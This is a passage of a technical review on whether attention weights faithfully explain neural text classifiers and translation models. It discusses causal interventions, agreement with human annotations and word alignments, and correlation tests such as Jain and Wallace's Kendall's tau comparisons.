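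In Grimsley and colleagues' simplest example, variable A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. To learn A's direct effect on C, an experimenter has to hold B fixed while changing A. In a second example, D affects H only through other variables, so holding all of those fixed would block the effect the experimenter wanted to measure. Grimsley and colleagues consider attention a hard case. It depends on everything the earlier layers compute, so they argue that no one can change it while holding the rest of the network fixed. They conclude that "by definition, attention is not explanation".

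This is too strong for the simple classifiers in the debate. An experimenter can let the encoder compute the hidden states, overwrite the attention weights, and then run the rest of the model. The hidden states affect the output both by determining the weights and by being multiplied by them. This is the three-variable pattern, with the hidden states as A, the weights as B and the output as C. Overwriting the weights changes B and leaves A unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the weights. Overwriting also stops the hidden states from determining the weights, but any intervention on the weights has to do that.

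The objection has more force for a single weight. Because the weights sum to 1, an experimenter who sets one of them to zero must either enlarge the others, which changes several weights at once, or let the sum fall below 1, which never happens in normal operation. Translation models are harder still to test this way, because the weights for one target word affect the decoder's next state, which affects the next weights and possibly the next word. In Gehring and colleagues' convolutional model, changing the weights in one layer also changes the scores in the layers above. The experimenter can legitimately either freeze these later quantities to isolate the direct effect of the weights or let them change to measure the total effect.

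A successful overwrite shows how the output depends on the weights for a given text and hidden states. It doesn't show how the model behaves without intervention, because the model would never produce the new weights for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this objection to Jain and Wallace, whose experiment separates the attention component from the other layers even though training adjusted them to work together. Ju and colleagues (2021), quoted by Bibal and colleagues, go further and say that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

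That goes too far, since a mechanic can learn what a valve does by setting it by hand. But the worry does apply to extreme settings. Bastings and Filippova point out that erasing part of an input may change the output because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data, not because the missing part was important. A context vector built from extreme weights could mislead researchers in the same way. Like erasure at the attention layer, overwriting the weights also tests positions rather than words.

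Later work on neural networks still seeks causal explanations, although Grimsley and colleagues gave up on them. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a method built on interchange interventions, which replace an internal component's values with those it takes on a different input. For attention, this would mean replacing the weights with those from another text of the same length. The model would at least have produced these weights itself, but they would still multiply hidden states from a different text.

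Grimsley and colleagues recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. Their example is the bridges of Königsberg, whose layout makes it impossible to cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. Attention does have explanations of this sort. In the Steam review classifier, the range of the tanh function explains why no word could stand out far from the rest. But this explains how the heat map looks, not why the model called a particular review positive.

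They are more persuasive about what readers take from a heat map. They argue that alternative weights aren't wrong just because they fall on words that seem irrelevant, since a real cause can be unintuitive. They use the term "causal fake news" for explanations that sound causal and satisfy people but have no experiment behind them.

### Do people choose the same words?

Readers' approval can't establish faithfulness, but it is direct evidence of plausibility, and several groups have collected it. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who took 200 samples from sentiment analysis and reading comprehension and asked judges whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. The judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Bibal and colleagues take this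 as a sign that the most attended words can form a plausible explanation. The kappa alone doesn't support that, because it could be just as high if the judges had agreed that many of the words were irrelevant.

Asking people to choose words themselves is a better design, because the model's choices can't influence theirs. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, published an early crowdsourced dataset for such comparisons. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the words important for classifying a text, and compared these words with the attention weights of several recurrent networks. According to Bibal and colleagues, the annotators agreed about 70% of the time. The weights of the bidirectional networks matched the human choices fairly well, particularly on words that the annotators agreed were important.

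How impressive 70% is depends on how agreement was counted. If leaving the same word unmarked counts as agreement, two people who each highlighted a random fifth of the words would agree on 68% of them (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). The better match on words that annotators agreed about is more informative. It suggests that attention finds the obvious words, such as strong adjectives in a review, and that where it differs from one person's choices, other people's choices often differ too.

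In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photo, the match was much poorer. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred photo with a question and let them sharpen parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. In the first of three versions, people saw only the blurred photo and the question. In the second, they also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough of the photo for someone else to answer. In the third, they saw the original photo as well.

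A second group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened photos and was correct 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% of the time, respectively, compared with 80.0% for the original photos. Das and colleagues judged the version with the blurred photo and the answer best. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

They compared the validation maps with the attention weights of two models, a Stacked Attention Network and a Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. The second model computes separate maps from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. They reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They also tested a model that predicts where people look when they view a photo for three seconds with no question to answer.

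| Compared with the human maps | Rank correlation, all maps | Rank correlation, centre-heavy maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Predicted eye movements, no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Bright patch in the centre | 0.458 | |
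| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

The models did better than chance, which would give a correlation of 0, but far worse than another person. They also did worse than the eye-movement predictions, which took no account of the question. An artificial map with the same bright central patch for every photo had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, because people tend to ask about things in the centre of a photo. Das and colleagues therefore removed the human maps that correlated positively with the central patch. The correlation for the eye-movement predictions then fell below zero, while the correlations for the two models stayed slightly above it.

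Das and colleagues find this promising because it suggests the models' attention has some connection with the question. But 0.114 is a weak correlation, and the drop from about 0.25 suggests that much of the original agreement came from a shared preference for the middle of the photo.

They also noticed that the more accurate model's attention matched people's slightly better. With only two models, that could easily be a coincidence, and one of the three maps from the more accurate model had the lowest score. Sood and colleagues (2020) later compared attention with eye-tracking data for question answering on text. According to Bibal and colleagues, human and model attention were more alike on easier tasks. LSTM and convolutional models performed worse when their attention differed more from people's, but XLNet, a transformer, did not.

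Even the human maps only roughly record what people used. The workers in the best version already knew the answer and sharpened what they thought someone else would need. Das and colleagues add that a region can be sufficient without being necessary. If the question is which animal is in the picture, any region that contains the whole cat is sufficient, however large, but people could usually still recognize the cat with random pixels of it blacked out.

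Close agreement with people would show that attention maps are plausible and that they could save readers time by pointing to the passage they would want to see in a long document. Physicians' ratings of attention maps are the same kind of evidence. Agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness at best, because it could arise without faithfulness. For example, an attention layer could learn that adjectives are usually informative and give them large weights in every review, while the output depended on information about the rest of the sentence that the encoder had stored in the adjectives' hidden states.

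Disagreement between attention maps and human judgment is just as hard to interpret. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found a significant amount of attention on punctuation in several datasets and concluded that the maps were not plausible. The models may have been using the punctuation marks themselves, or summaries of the sentence stored at those positions, or the weights may have had little to do with the output. People would find the map implausible in all three cases, but in the first it would be faithful.

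## Do translation models attend to the words they are translating?

Researchers can check a translation model's attention weights against word alignments, which are links between source and target words that people can draw without seeing the model. In the phrase-based systems that preceded neural ones, the alignment also explained the translation. According to the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), such a system generates each target phrase from a unique source phrase, so the alignment records where each target phrase came from. Neural models don't make these links. To derive them from attention, researchers usually link each target word to the source word with the largest weight.

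### Making and scoring alignments

People who align sentences by hand mark a link as sure if the correspondence is clear and as possible if it is debatable. A widely used German-English set, the RWTH data, has 508 sentence pairs and 10,534 links, 91% of them sure.

Hand alignment is slow, so researchers also use statistical aligners, which learn from sentence pairs alone. Suppose there are only two pairs, "das Haus" with "the house" and "das Buch" with "the book". At first the aligner treats every pairing as equally likely, so it splits the credit for "house" equally between "das" and "Haus". It then adds up the credit each German word has received. "House" supplies half of the total for "Haus" but only a quarter of the total for "das", which also received credit from "the" (twice) and "book". In the second round the aligner therefore assigns two thirds of the credit for "house" to "Haus",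 and further rounds widen the gap. GIZA++, the best-known aligner, adds information such as word positions and how many target words a source word tends to produce. fast_align is faster and simpler. Researchers often run an aligner in both directions and merge the two sets of links.

The alignment error rate (AER) compares a set of links A with the links people made. If S is the set of sure links and P contains both the sure and the possible ones, then

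AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count links and 0 is the best score. Suppose people marked four sure links and one possible link. An aligner proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong. Its AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 0.22. Leaving out a possible link costs nothing. Taking the largest weight in each row puts attention at a small disadvantage, since it gives every target word exactly one link, including words that have no counterpart in the source.

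### A matrix shifted by one word

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares attention with word alignment in six recurrent translation systems from the University of Edinburgh. Koehn and Knowles had no manual word alignments for these systems' own translations, so they used the automatic aligner fast_align as the standard. Their match score is the share of target words whose most heavily weighted source word is also the one fast_align chose. Their probability-mass score is the average share of a target word's attention that falls on the source words fast_align chose. Both scores ignore target words that fast_align left unaligned.

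| Language | Match, into English | Match, from English | Probability mass, into English | Probability mass, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

In five directions, the largest weight fell on the expected word about three times out of four. Some of the remaining mismatches must be mistakes by fast_align. Koehn and Knowles call the German-English system an outlier. In the sentence they plotted, all the large weights appear to be one position away from where they should be, although the system translated well. But they report seeing equally large divergence with other training data, and say they are "not aware of any intuitive explanation" for it.

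A neighbouring hidden state may carry the word's information. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, and its backward pass processes the fifth word just before the fourth, so the hidden state at position 4 can retain most of the information about the fifth word. (The forward pass can do the same for the preceding word.) The decoder could then translate the fifth word with all its attention on position 4. Training rewards only correct translations, so it would not move the weight back to position 5.

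If this is what happened, deleting the fifth source word should affect that word's translation more than deleting the fourth would, even though the fourth has the large weight. Koehn and Knowles did not run this test, so the idea remains a guess. If it is correct, a heat map can be wrong about nearly every word of a good translation, but the errors would be regular enough for a reader who knew about the shift to correct them.

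### Verbs and nouns

Translating from German to English does not always produce the shift. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two recurrent models for this direction and compared their attention with the hand-made RWTH links. The first model computes each row of weights without using information about its earlier attention. The second uses input-feeding, which passes the decoder's previous output vector, computed partly from the previous context vector, into the next step. The AER was 0.60 for the first model and 0.37 for the second, compared with 0.31 for GIZA++. A consistent shift by one word would have given a much higher error than 0.37.

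Merging links from both directions gave GIZA++ an advantage, so the second model may be closer to it than these figures suggest. The second model also translated the same sentences better, scoring 27.18 BLEU against the first model's 23.85. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) similarly found that models that translated better had more concentrated attention, which agreed more with statistical alignments. It cautions that close agreement doesn't guarantee a good translation.

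Ghader and Monz then looked at different kinds of words, using a measure that takes in the whole row of weights. For target word t it is

L_t = −Σ_i A_ti log α_ti

where A_ti divides a total of 1 equally among the source words that people linked to word t. If there is one such word and it has a weight of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If its weight is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. In the input-feeding model, the average loss for verbs was almost twice that for nouns. Nouns gave 68% of their attention to the aligned words, verbs 49%, and particles such as "off" and "up" only 36%. The average over all words was 54%.

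Yet the model gave higher probabilities, on average, to the verbs in the human translation than to the nouns. For verbs, there was also little correlation between how much attention differed from the alignment and how badly the model predicted the word. Ghader and Monz conclude that the attention to unaligned words is useful, because translating a verb requires information from other parts of the sentence. When the model predicted verbs, 16% of its attention to unaligned words went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each went to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. All of these can affect which English verb form is right.

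This is plausible, but the comparison with nouns doesn't establish it. Nouns are more varied and more often rare, and the English words already produced may narrow down a verb more than a noun, so verbs could be easier to predict despite the stray attention. The attention to punctuation is also hard to explain with this theory. Punctuation received 14% of the stray attention for verbs and 16% for nouns, the largest share of any category for nouns, but a comma seldom helps in choosing a noun. The encoder in these models reads only from left to right, so a full stop could again hold a summary of the whole sentence, or the weight on it may have had no use.

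Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model's attention to follow statistical alignments. If attention's departures from those alignments were mostly errors, this training should improve translation across most kinds of text. Ghader and Monz report that Chen and colleagues (2016) found large gains on e-commerce texts, which are full of product names, but little gain elsewhere, and that Liu and colleagues (2016) found some improvement. These results suggest that many departures are harmless or useful, at least outside names and other nouns.

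### Better alignments from the same models

Two studies from 2019 recovered much better alignments from trained models without changing the models. This is good reason to doubt that a high AER means a model has never learned which words correspond.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, scored each source word by how a small change in its embedding would affect the probability of a particular target word:

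ψ(s_i, t_j) = (∂p(t_j) / ∂e_i) · e_i

Here e_i is the embedding of source word s_i, and p(t_j) is the probability of target word t_j. Unlike an attention weight, this score can be negative and can differ between two candidate translations at the same step. In one German sentence, "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in the English translation. An older formula that ignored the sign gave "nur" a high score for "should", while the new formula gave it a strongly negative score, so it did not link the two words.

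Ding and colleagues also averaged the scores over 30 copies of each sentence with random noise added to the embeddings. They used forced decoding, in which the model processes a given human translation word by word instead of generating its own, so that they could compare the results with links that people had made. The table gives the AER after merging both directions.

| Links from | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
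|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional model, attention | 0.375 | 0.220 | 0.391 |
| Convolutional model, saliency with noise | 0.223 | 0.085 | 0.272 |
| LSTM, attention | 0.369 | 0.258 | 0.409 |
| LSTM, saliency with noise | 0.237 | 0.138 | 0.320 |
| Transformer, attention | 0.423 | 0.338 | 0.433 |
| Transformer, saliency with noise | 0.290 | 0.153 | 0.327 |
| fast_align | 0.270 | 0.105 | 0.321 |
| GIZA++ | 0.214 | 0.059 | 0.279 |

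Saliency with noise beat attention in every model and language pair. In the convolutional model it also beat fast_align, a program built for alignment. The noise was essential for the LSTM. Without it, saliency's German-English error was 0.386, slightly higher than attention's, so a plain gradient is not automatically a better guide. Averaging the attention weights over noisy copies made them worse, so noise alone doesn't explain the gain.

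These error rates can be compared only within a study. GIZA++ had an error rate of 0.214 in Ding and colleagues' experiment and 0.31 in Ghader and Monz's, although both used 508 German-English test sentences. The LSTM also trailed GIZA++ by much more in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which they attribute largely to using word pieces instead of whole words.

The comparison puts the transformer at a disadvantage, because Ding and colleagues used only the last of its several attention layers. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019; not the team that erased words from reviews) measured every layer of a six-layer transformer. For Chinese-English, the third layer had an AER of 0.452 and the sixth 0.921. Counting how often words occur together in the training data, without a translation model, gave 0.657.

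Li and colleagues replaced one source word at a time with a vector of zeros and recorded how much the probability of each target word fell. They then linked each target word to the source word whose replacement lowered its probability most. This gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.418 for Chinese-English and 0.428 for German-English, compared with 0.452 and 0.540 for the best layer of attention. fast_align still did better, with 0.366 and 0.266.

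The errors were concentrated in words that depended more on the preceding English words than on the source. For these the Chinese-English AER was 0.633, and for the rest it was 0.330. One example is "a" in "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". Chinese has no article here, but the method has to choose some source word and links "a" to the Chinese for "navigator". When Li and colleagues also measured the effect of removing earlier target words, they could trace "a" to "is". No row of attention weights over the source could show this. (Fast_align did worse on these words too, so they are probably hard to align by any method.)

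Forced decoding may itself add errors, because it makes a model account for words it would not have produced. Li and colleagues therefore had people align 200 of the transformer's own Chinese-English translations. Their method had an AER of 0.204 on these, compared with 0.252 for fast_align. This improvement requires extra computing time, since the model must process the sentence again for every source word. *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021) timed a similar procedure at 1.5 seconds per sentence pair on an ordinary processor, whereas attention weights are already computed during translation.

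### Replacing the weights during translation

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested whether changing the attention weights in a German-English LSTM translator changes the translation, which none of these comparisons does. They changed the weights for one target word at a time, left the rest of the translation as it was, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They reported results for function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from those for content words.

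| Weights used instead | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random reordering | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the top word | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread equally | 86% | 86% |
| All weight on the last source position | 20% | 2% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |

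In one example from Moradi and colleagues, the model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". It still produces "accessible" when "verfügbar" gets no weight and the word just before it, "alle" ("everyone"), gets the most. Moradi and colleagues argue that the same decision should not have contradictory explanations, and conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain a translation model's choices. They add that 68% and 21% are lower bounds, since they tried only three kinds of alternative weights.

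For content words, though, the table seems to support attention as an explanation. The model still produced 83% of them when all the weight was on the top word, but only 15% when that word's weight was removed. So the hidden state with the most attention was usually enough to produce the word, and the others usually could not replace it. The "accessible" example is the exception. Some of the losses may be an artefact, because removing a top weight close to 1 magnifies the tiny and perhaps meaningless weights that remain. But the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

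The results for the last source position also suggest that this encoder kept information fairly local. If the final hidden state had summarized the sentence well, the model would have preserved more than 2% of the content words using that state alone.

Function words depend much less on the attention weights than content words do. The model still produced 96% of its "'t" tokens, as in "don't", and 94% of its end-of-sentence markers under at least one set of alternative weights. Moradi and colleagues therefore warn against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early. Many of the content words that stayed the same come from stock phrases. "Course" was unchanged 87% of the time and "states" 73%, presumably because "of" and "united" had already made them likely.

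Moradi and colleagues noticed that when all attention weights were set to zero, the only words that stayed the same were commas, and they inferred that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention. Their counts suggest instead that the model may produce a comma at every step when it receives an empty context vector. Nine percent of the function words, about 8,500, stayed the same, and the translations contain 8,582 commas, so nearly every comma was unchanged.

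### Correspondence and influence

Comparing attention with the alignment does not show whether the model used the words it attended to. A weight can match the alignment but have little effect on the translation, as with the final "a" of "il y a", which the decoder can predict with little help from the source. Conversely, if the shifted German-English system did store each word's information in a neighbouring hidden state, its translations depended on weights that a comparison with fast_align counts as errors.

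Alignments made by people or by fast_align describe which words correspond in two languages, and they don't depend on which model produced the translation. So a low AER shows that the attention weights are plausible, but it can't show that they are faithful. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* does not make this distinction when it evaluates a system's "explainability" by how well attention agrees with statistical alignments.

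The better alignments of Ding and colleagues and Li and colleagues have a stronger claim to faithfulness, because their methods measure how the output responds to a change in the source. The methods support this claim more than the low AER does. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because alignments are ambiguous and errors can come from the model, the method or the alignment itself.

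Recurrent translation models mostly attend to the words they are translating, though this varies greatly between systems and kinds of words. The evidence is less complete on whether the models need the positions they attend to most. Moradi and colleagues' results suggest that the position with the top weight is usually needed when the model produces a content word, and much less often when it produces a function word. But they tested only one model, and they changed the weights on hidden states, not the source words themselves.

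### Alignments from translation models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on alignment often bypasses the decoder's attention. Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025), in *TransAlign*, say that attention between decoder and encoder gives poor alignments in transformers. They instead run the encoder of a multilingual translation model on each sentence separately and compute a matrix of dot products between the two sets of hidden states. They apply one softmax along the rows and another along the columns, and link two words if both values exceed 0.001.

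Without any training on alignments, the method had an alignment error rate ranging from 0.068 for English-French to 0.432 for English-Japanese. It had the lowest error rate of the three aligners compared in four of the eight language pairs, and in six when words with little meaning of their own were left out. The method works on any pair of sentences, including human translations, so the word links it finds can't explain why a decoder chose a word.

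Attention weights are still useful in live speech translation, where a system must decide when it has received enough speech to continue. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, built such a system around Gemma-4, a large language model with no separate encoder, so the source and the translation are parts of one text. The model has many attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights computed in parallel. For each language pair, they chose the eight heads whose largest weights best matched word alignments produced by another language model, GPT-5-mini. The system drafts a few words at a time and stops where the largest weights of these heads fall too far beyond the source words it has already received.

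With a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.76 BLEU for English-German, against 22.35 for the competition's baseline, but it scored below the baseline for English-Chinese. In a diagnostic test, only 17% of the attention went to the source, and most of the rest went to other parts of the prompt. For this purpose, the weights only need to show which source word a draft word corresponds to.

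Finding out what a head contributes to the translation requires intervening on it. *Translation Heads* (2026) disabled heads in language models and measured how much the translations suffered. When the models translated from English, disabling 1% of the heads that identify the target language was enough to stop the models from writing in it. Disabling heads that carry the meaning of the sentence degraded the translations more gradually.

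## Do the most attended items matter most to the output?

Researchers can compare a translation model's attention with word alignments. Text classifiers have no equivalent, so researchers measured how much each part of a text affects the output and checked whether the parts with the most attention have the largest effect. In 2019, Jain and Wallace did this for the input words, and Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did it for the hidden states.

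### The importance of a word

Jain and Wallace trained models on ten English datasets. Seven have two classes, and the model has to decide, for example, whether a movie review is positive or negative, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey, or whether a hospital's discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes. Two consist of questions, one about the CNN articles that Hermann and colleagues had used and the other (bAbI) about artificial stories with sentences like "Sandra travelled to the garden". The last, SNLI, pairs premises with hypotheses. The average text has 8 words in the easiest bAbI task and about 2,200 in the discharge summaries of patients with anemia.

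Their main model is a standard BiLSTM classifier with additive attention. In question-answering and sentence-pair tasks, the attention scores also depend on a vector for the question or the hypothesis.

To calculate gradient importance, they take the derivative of the output y with respect to the input at position t and drop the sign:

g_t = |∂y / ∂x_t|

Here x_t is a number that equals 1 for the word at position t. The derivative is the rate at which the output would change if this number moved slightly away from 1. A text can't contain 0.99 of a word, but the calculation makes sense because the model first turns words into vectors. The result is the same as multiplying the gradient for the word's embedding by the embedding, as Ding and colleagues did for translation, except that they kept the sign.

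Changing a word normally changes the attention weights too. Jain and Wallace hold the weights fixed when they calculate the gradient, because they want to know how the output would respond to each word with the weights shown in the heat map. This leaves out any influence a word has on the output by changing its own weight or those of other words.

Holding the weights fixed also builds some agreement into the comparison. With a linear output layer, the derivative of the class score is

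Σ_j α_j (w · ∂h_j/∂x_t)

If word t affected only its own hidden state, this sum would have a single term, and that term would contain α_t. A larger attention weight would then directly raise the word's gradient importance. In a BiLSTM, word t can affect every hidden state, so its importance also depends on the weights at all the other positions. (Jain and Wallace did find much closer agreement with a simple encoder that keeps the words separate.)

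"Attention is not Explanation" measures a word's leave-one-out importance by deleting the word and running the whole model again, so the attention weights can change too. The importance is the total variation distance between the original output and the new one. In a two-class task, this is the change in the probability of either class, so if deleting "superb" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.90 to 0.65, its importance is 0.25. Scoring every word in a 100-word text takes 100 extra runs.

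### Counting pairs of words

Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and asks whether two measures put the pair in the same order. Suppose a model gives these values for the sentence "The acting was truly superb":

| | superb | truly | acting | was | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

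Five words make ten pairs. "Truly" and "acting" are in opposite order in the two rows, as are "was" and "the", and the other eight pairs are in the same order. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

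The table shows the average τ for the BiLSTM. Rows with several values have one for each class or, for bAbI, one for each of three tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from movie reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 |
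| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions | 8, 67, 421 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 |
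| SNLI | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. In an average IMDB review, attention and gradient importance therefore agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings. For 20 Newsgroups, they agree on only 54% to 57%. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeats the gradient comparison on two collections of medical notes and also reports only a modest correlation for the BiLSTM.

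Nearly all the correlations in the long texts are statistically significant, including every one for the discharge summaries, but a long text has so many words that even a weak correlation is significant. Correlations also vary a good deal among short texts. In SST the standard deviation is about 0.2, so attention matches the gradient quite well in some sentences and hardly at all in others.

The correlations for 20 Newsgroups may be very low partly because that model gains little from attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same kind of model with equal weights and got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.934, compared with 0.942 for ordinary attention. But equal weights also did about as well as ordinary attention on AG News, where the correlations are much higher, so this can't be the whole explanation.

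### Are gradients and deletions a fair standard?

A low correlation between attention and another measure of importance counts against attention only if the other measure is right. Jain and Wallace accept that neither gradients nor leave-one-out importance is the "ground truth", and that how strong the correlation must be is subjective. They base their argument on attention's poor agreement with both measures.

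Leave-one-out and gradient measures both have known faults. If a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word alone may leave the prediction unchanged, so both words would get low leave-one-out scores. A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to an input, and Bastings and Filippova point out that it can be close to zero in a well-trained model even when the input matters. They also find it odd to judge attention by gradients, since a researcher who trusts gradients could use them as the explanation.

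Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out importance agree much better with each other than either does with attention. On average, their correlation with each other is more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance, and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between attention and gradients. SNLI is the exception. This is reasonable evidence that the two measures reflect something that attention doesn't. But both measure how the output responds to changes in the input, so they could share some errors, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

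Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested how far such agreement extends in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They trained the same kind of BiLSTM and calculated word importance with five newer methods that take the whole model into account. On IMDB reviews, the five methods correlated with attention at only 0.20 to 0.25, but with each other at 0.56 to 0.74, excluding two pairs in which one method is built on the other. On SNLI, however, they agreed no better with each other (0.16 to 0.27, excluding the same pairs) than with attention (0.22 to 0.32).

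Other explanation methods roughly agree on which words matter in movie reviews, but attention disagrees with them. On pairs of sentences, the other methods don't agree even with each other. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They recommend that people check whether explanations fit their intuition for the use at hand, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, that would test whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

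Researchers can avoid the need for a standard by modifying a dataset so that they know which words correlate with the label, as *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) does. In most training runs, the attention weights on those words were at best higher than the weights on nearby words, and larger variations elsewhere in the text easily obscured the difference. This is stronger evidence against attention than a low correlation with gradients, although a model may behave differently on unaltered text.

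### The long tail of unimportant words

Kendall's τ counts all pairs equally, so in the sentence about the acting, the order of "was" and "the" matters as much as the order of "superb" and "truly". A measure that also ranked "superb" first but reversed the other four words would have a τ of −0.2. A measure that ranked "superb" last but kept the other four in order would score higher, at +0.2, even though it misplaced the one word that a reader of the heat map would care about.

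The problem grows with the length of the text. A 179-word review has 15,931 pairs of words, and about 89% of them include none of the ten most important words. If attention and gradients agreed perfectly on the top ten and ordered the rest at random, τ would be only about 0.11. Most people would still call that heat map a success, though 0.11 is far below the 0.37 that Jain and Wallace found for IMDB. Perfect agreement on the top five words and random order below them would give about 0.08, the value for 20 Newsgroups. These averages don't show whether the top words actually agreed.

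Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words may add noise, but reply that noise should then also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, which it doesn't do to the same extent. But noise needn't affect all three measures equally. Gradients and deletions might both rank "was" slightly above "the" because it matters slightly more, while the difference between attention weights of 0.002 and 0.001 might be meaningless. The reply shows that the low correlations aren't just a result of using τ on long texts, but it leaves open whether attention agrees with the other measures about the highest-ranked words.

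They concede this possibility too, and say it is hard to decide how many top words to compare and how to correlate two lists that contain different words. Mohankumar and colleagues, in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), call τ misleading because of the noise among low-ranked words. They use Pearson correlation instead, which compares the values themselves and so depends more on large ones. For image models, *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compares attention weights with importance scores and reports a τ of about 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7. That cosine similarity is weak evidence of agreement, because two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have one of about 0.75.

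Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested importance measures without using correlations in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). Using Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and eight of their tasks, they masked the 10% of words that a measure ranked highest and retrained the model on the masked texts. They then recalculated the importance of the remaining words, masked another 10%, and repeated the process. If a measure finds the words that matter, performance should fall faster than when random words are masked. They scored each measure on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 100 would mean that performance collapsed at once.

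On IMDB, attention scored 29.8, compared with 28.4 for the gradient multiplied by the input, which is close to Jain and Wallace's measure. Attention scored much higher than the gradient measure on SNLI (36.5 against −10.7) but lower on SST (15.7 against 28.0). Performance tended to fall most with the first 10% or 20% of the words, which suggests that the measures are most reliable at the top of their rankings.

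The IMDB result is evidence against the idea that a τ of 0.37 discredits attention. It seems that two measures can order the words quite differently and still be about equally good at finding useful ones. But Madsen and colleagues note that because they retrain the model at every step, their scores apply to a kind of model on a given task and can't be used to confirm that the heat map for a particular review is faithful.

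All these tests of importance also ignore whether a word pushes towards or away from the output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation should identify this direction as well as the strength of the effect. Jain and Wallace discard the sign of the gradient, and a distance between two outputs has no sign. Ignoring direction favours attention in the comparison, because attention weights can't be negative.

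### Erasing a hidden state

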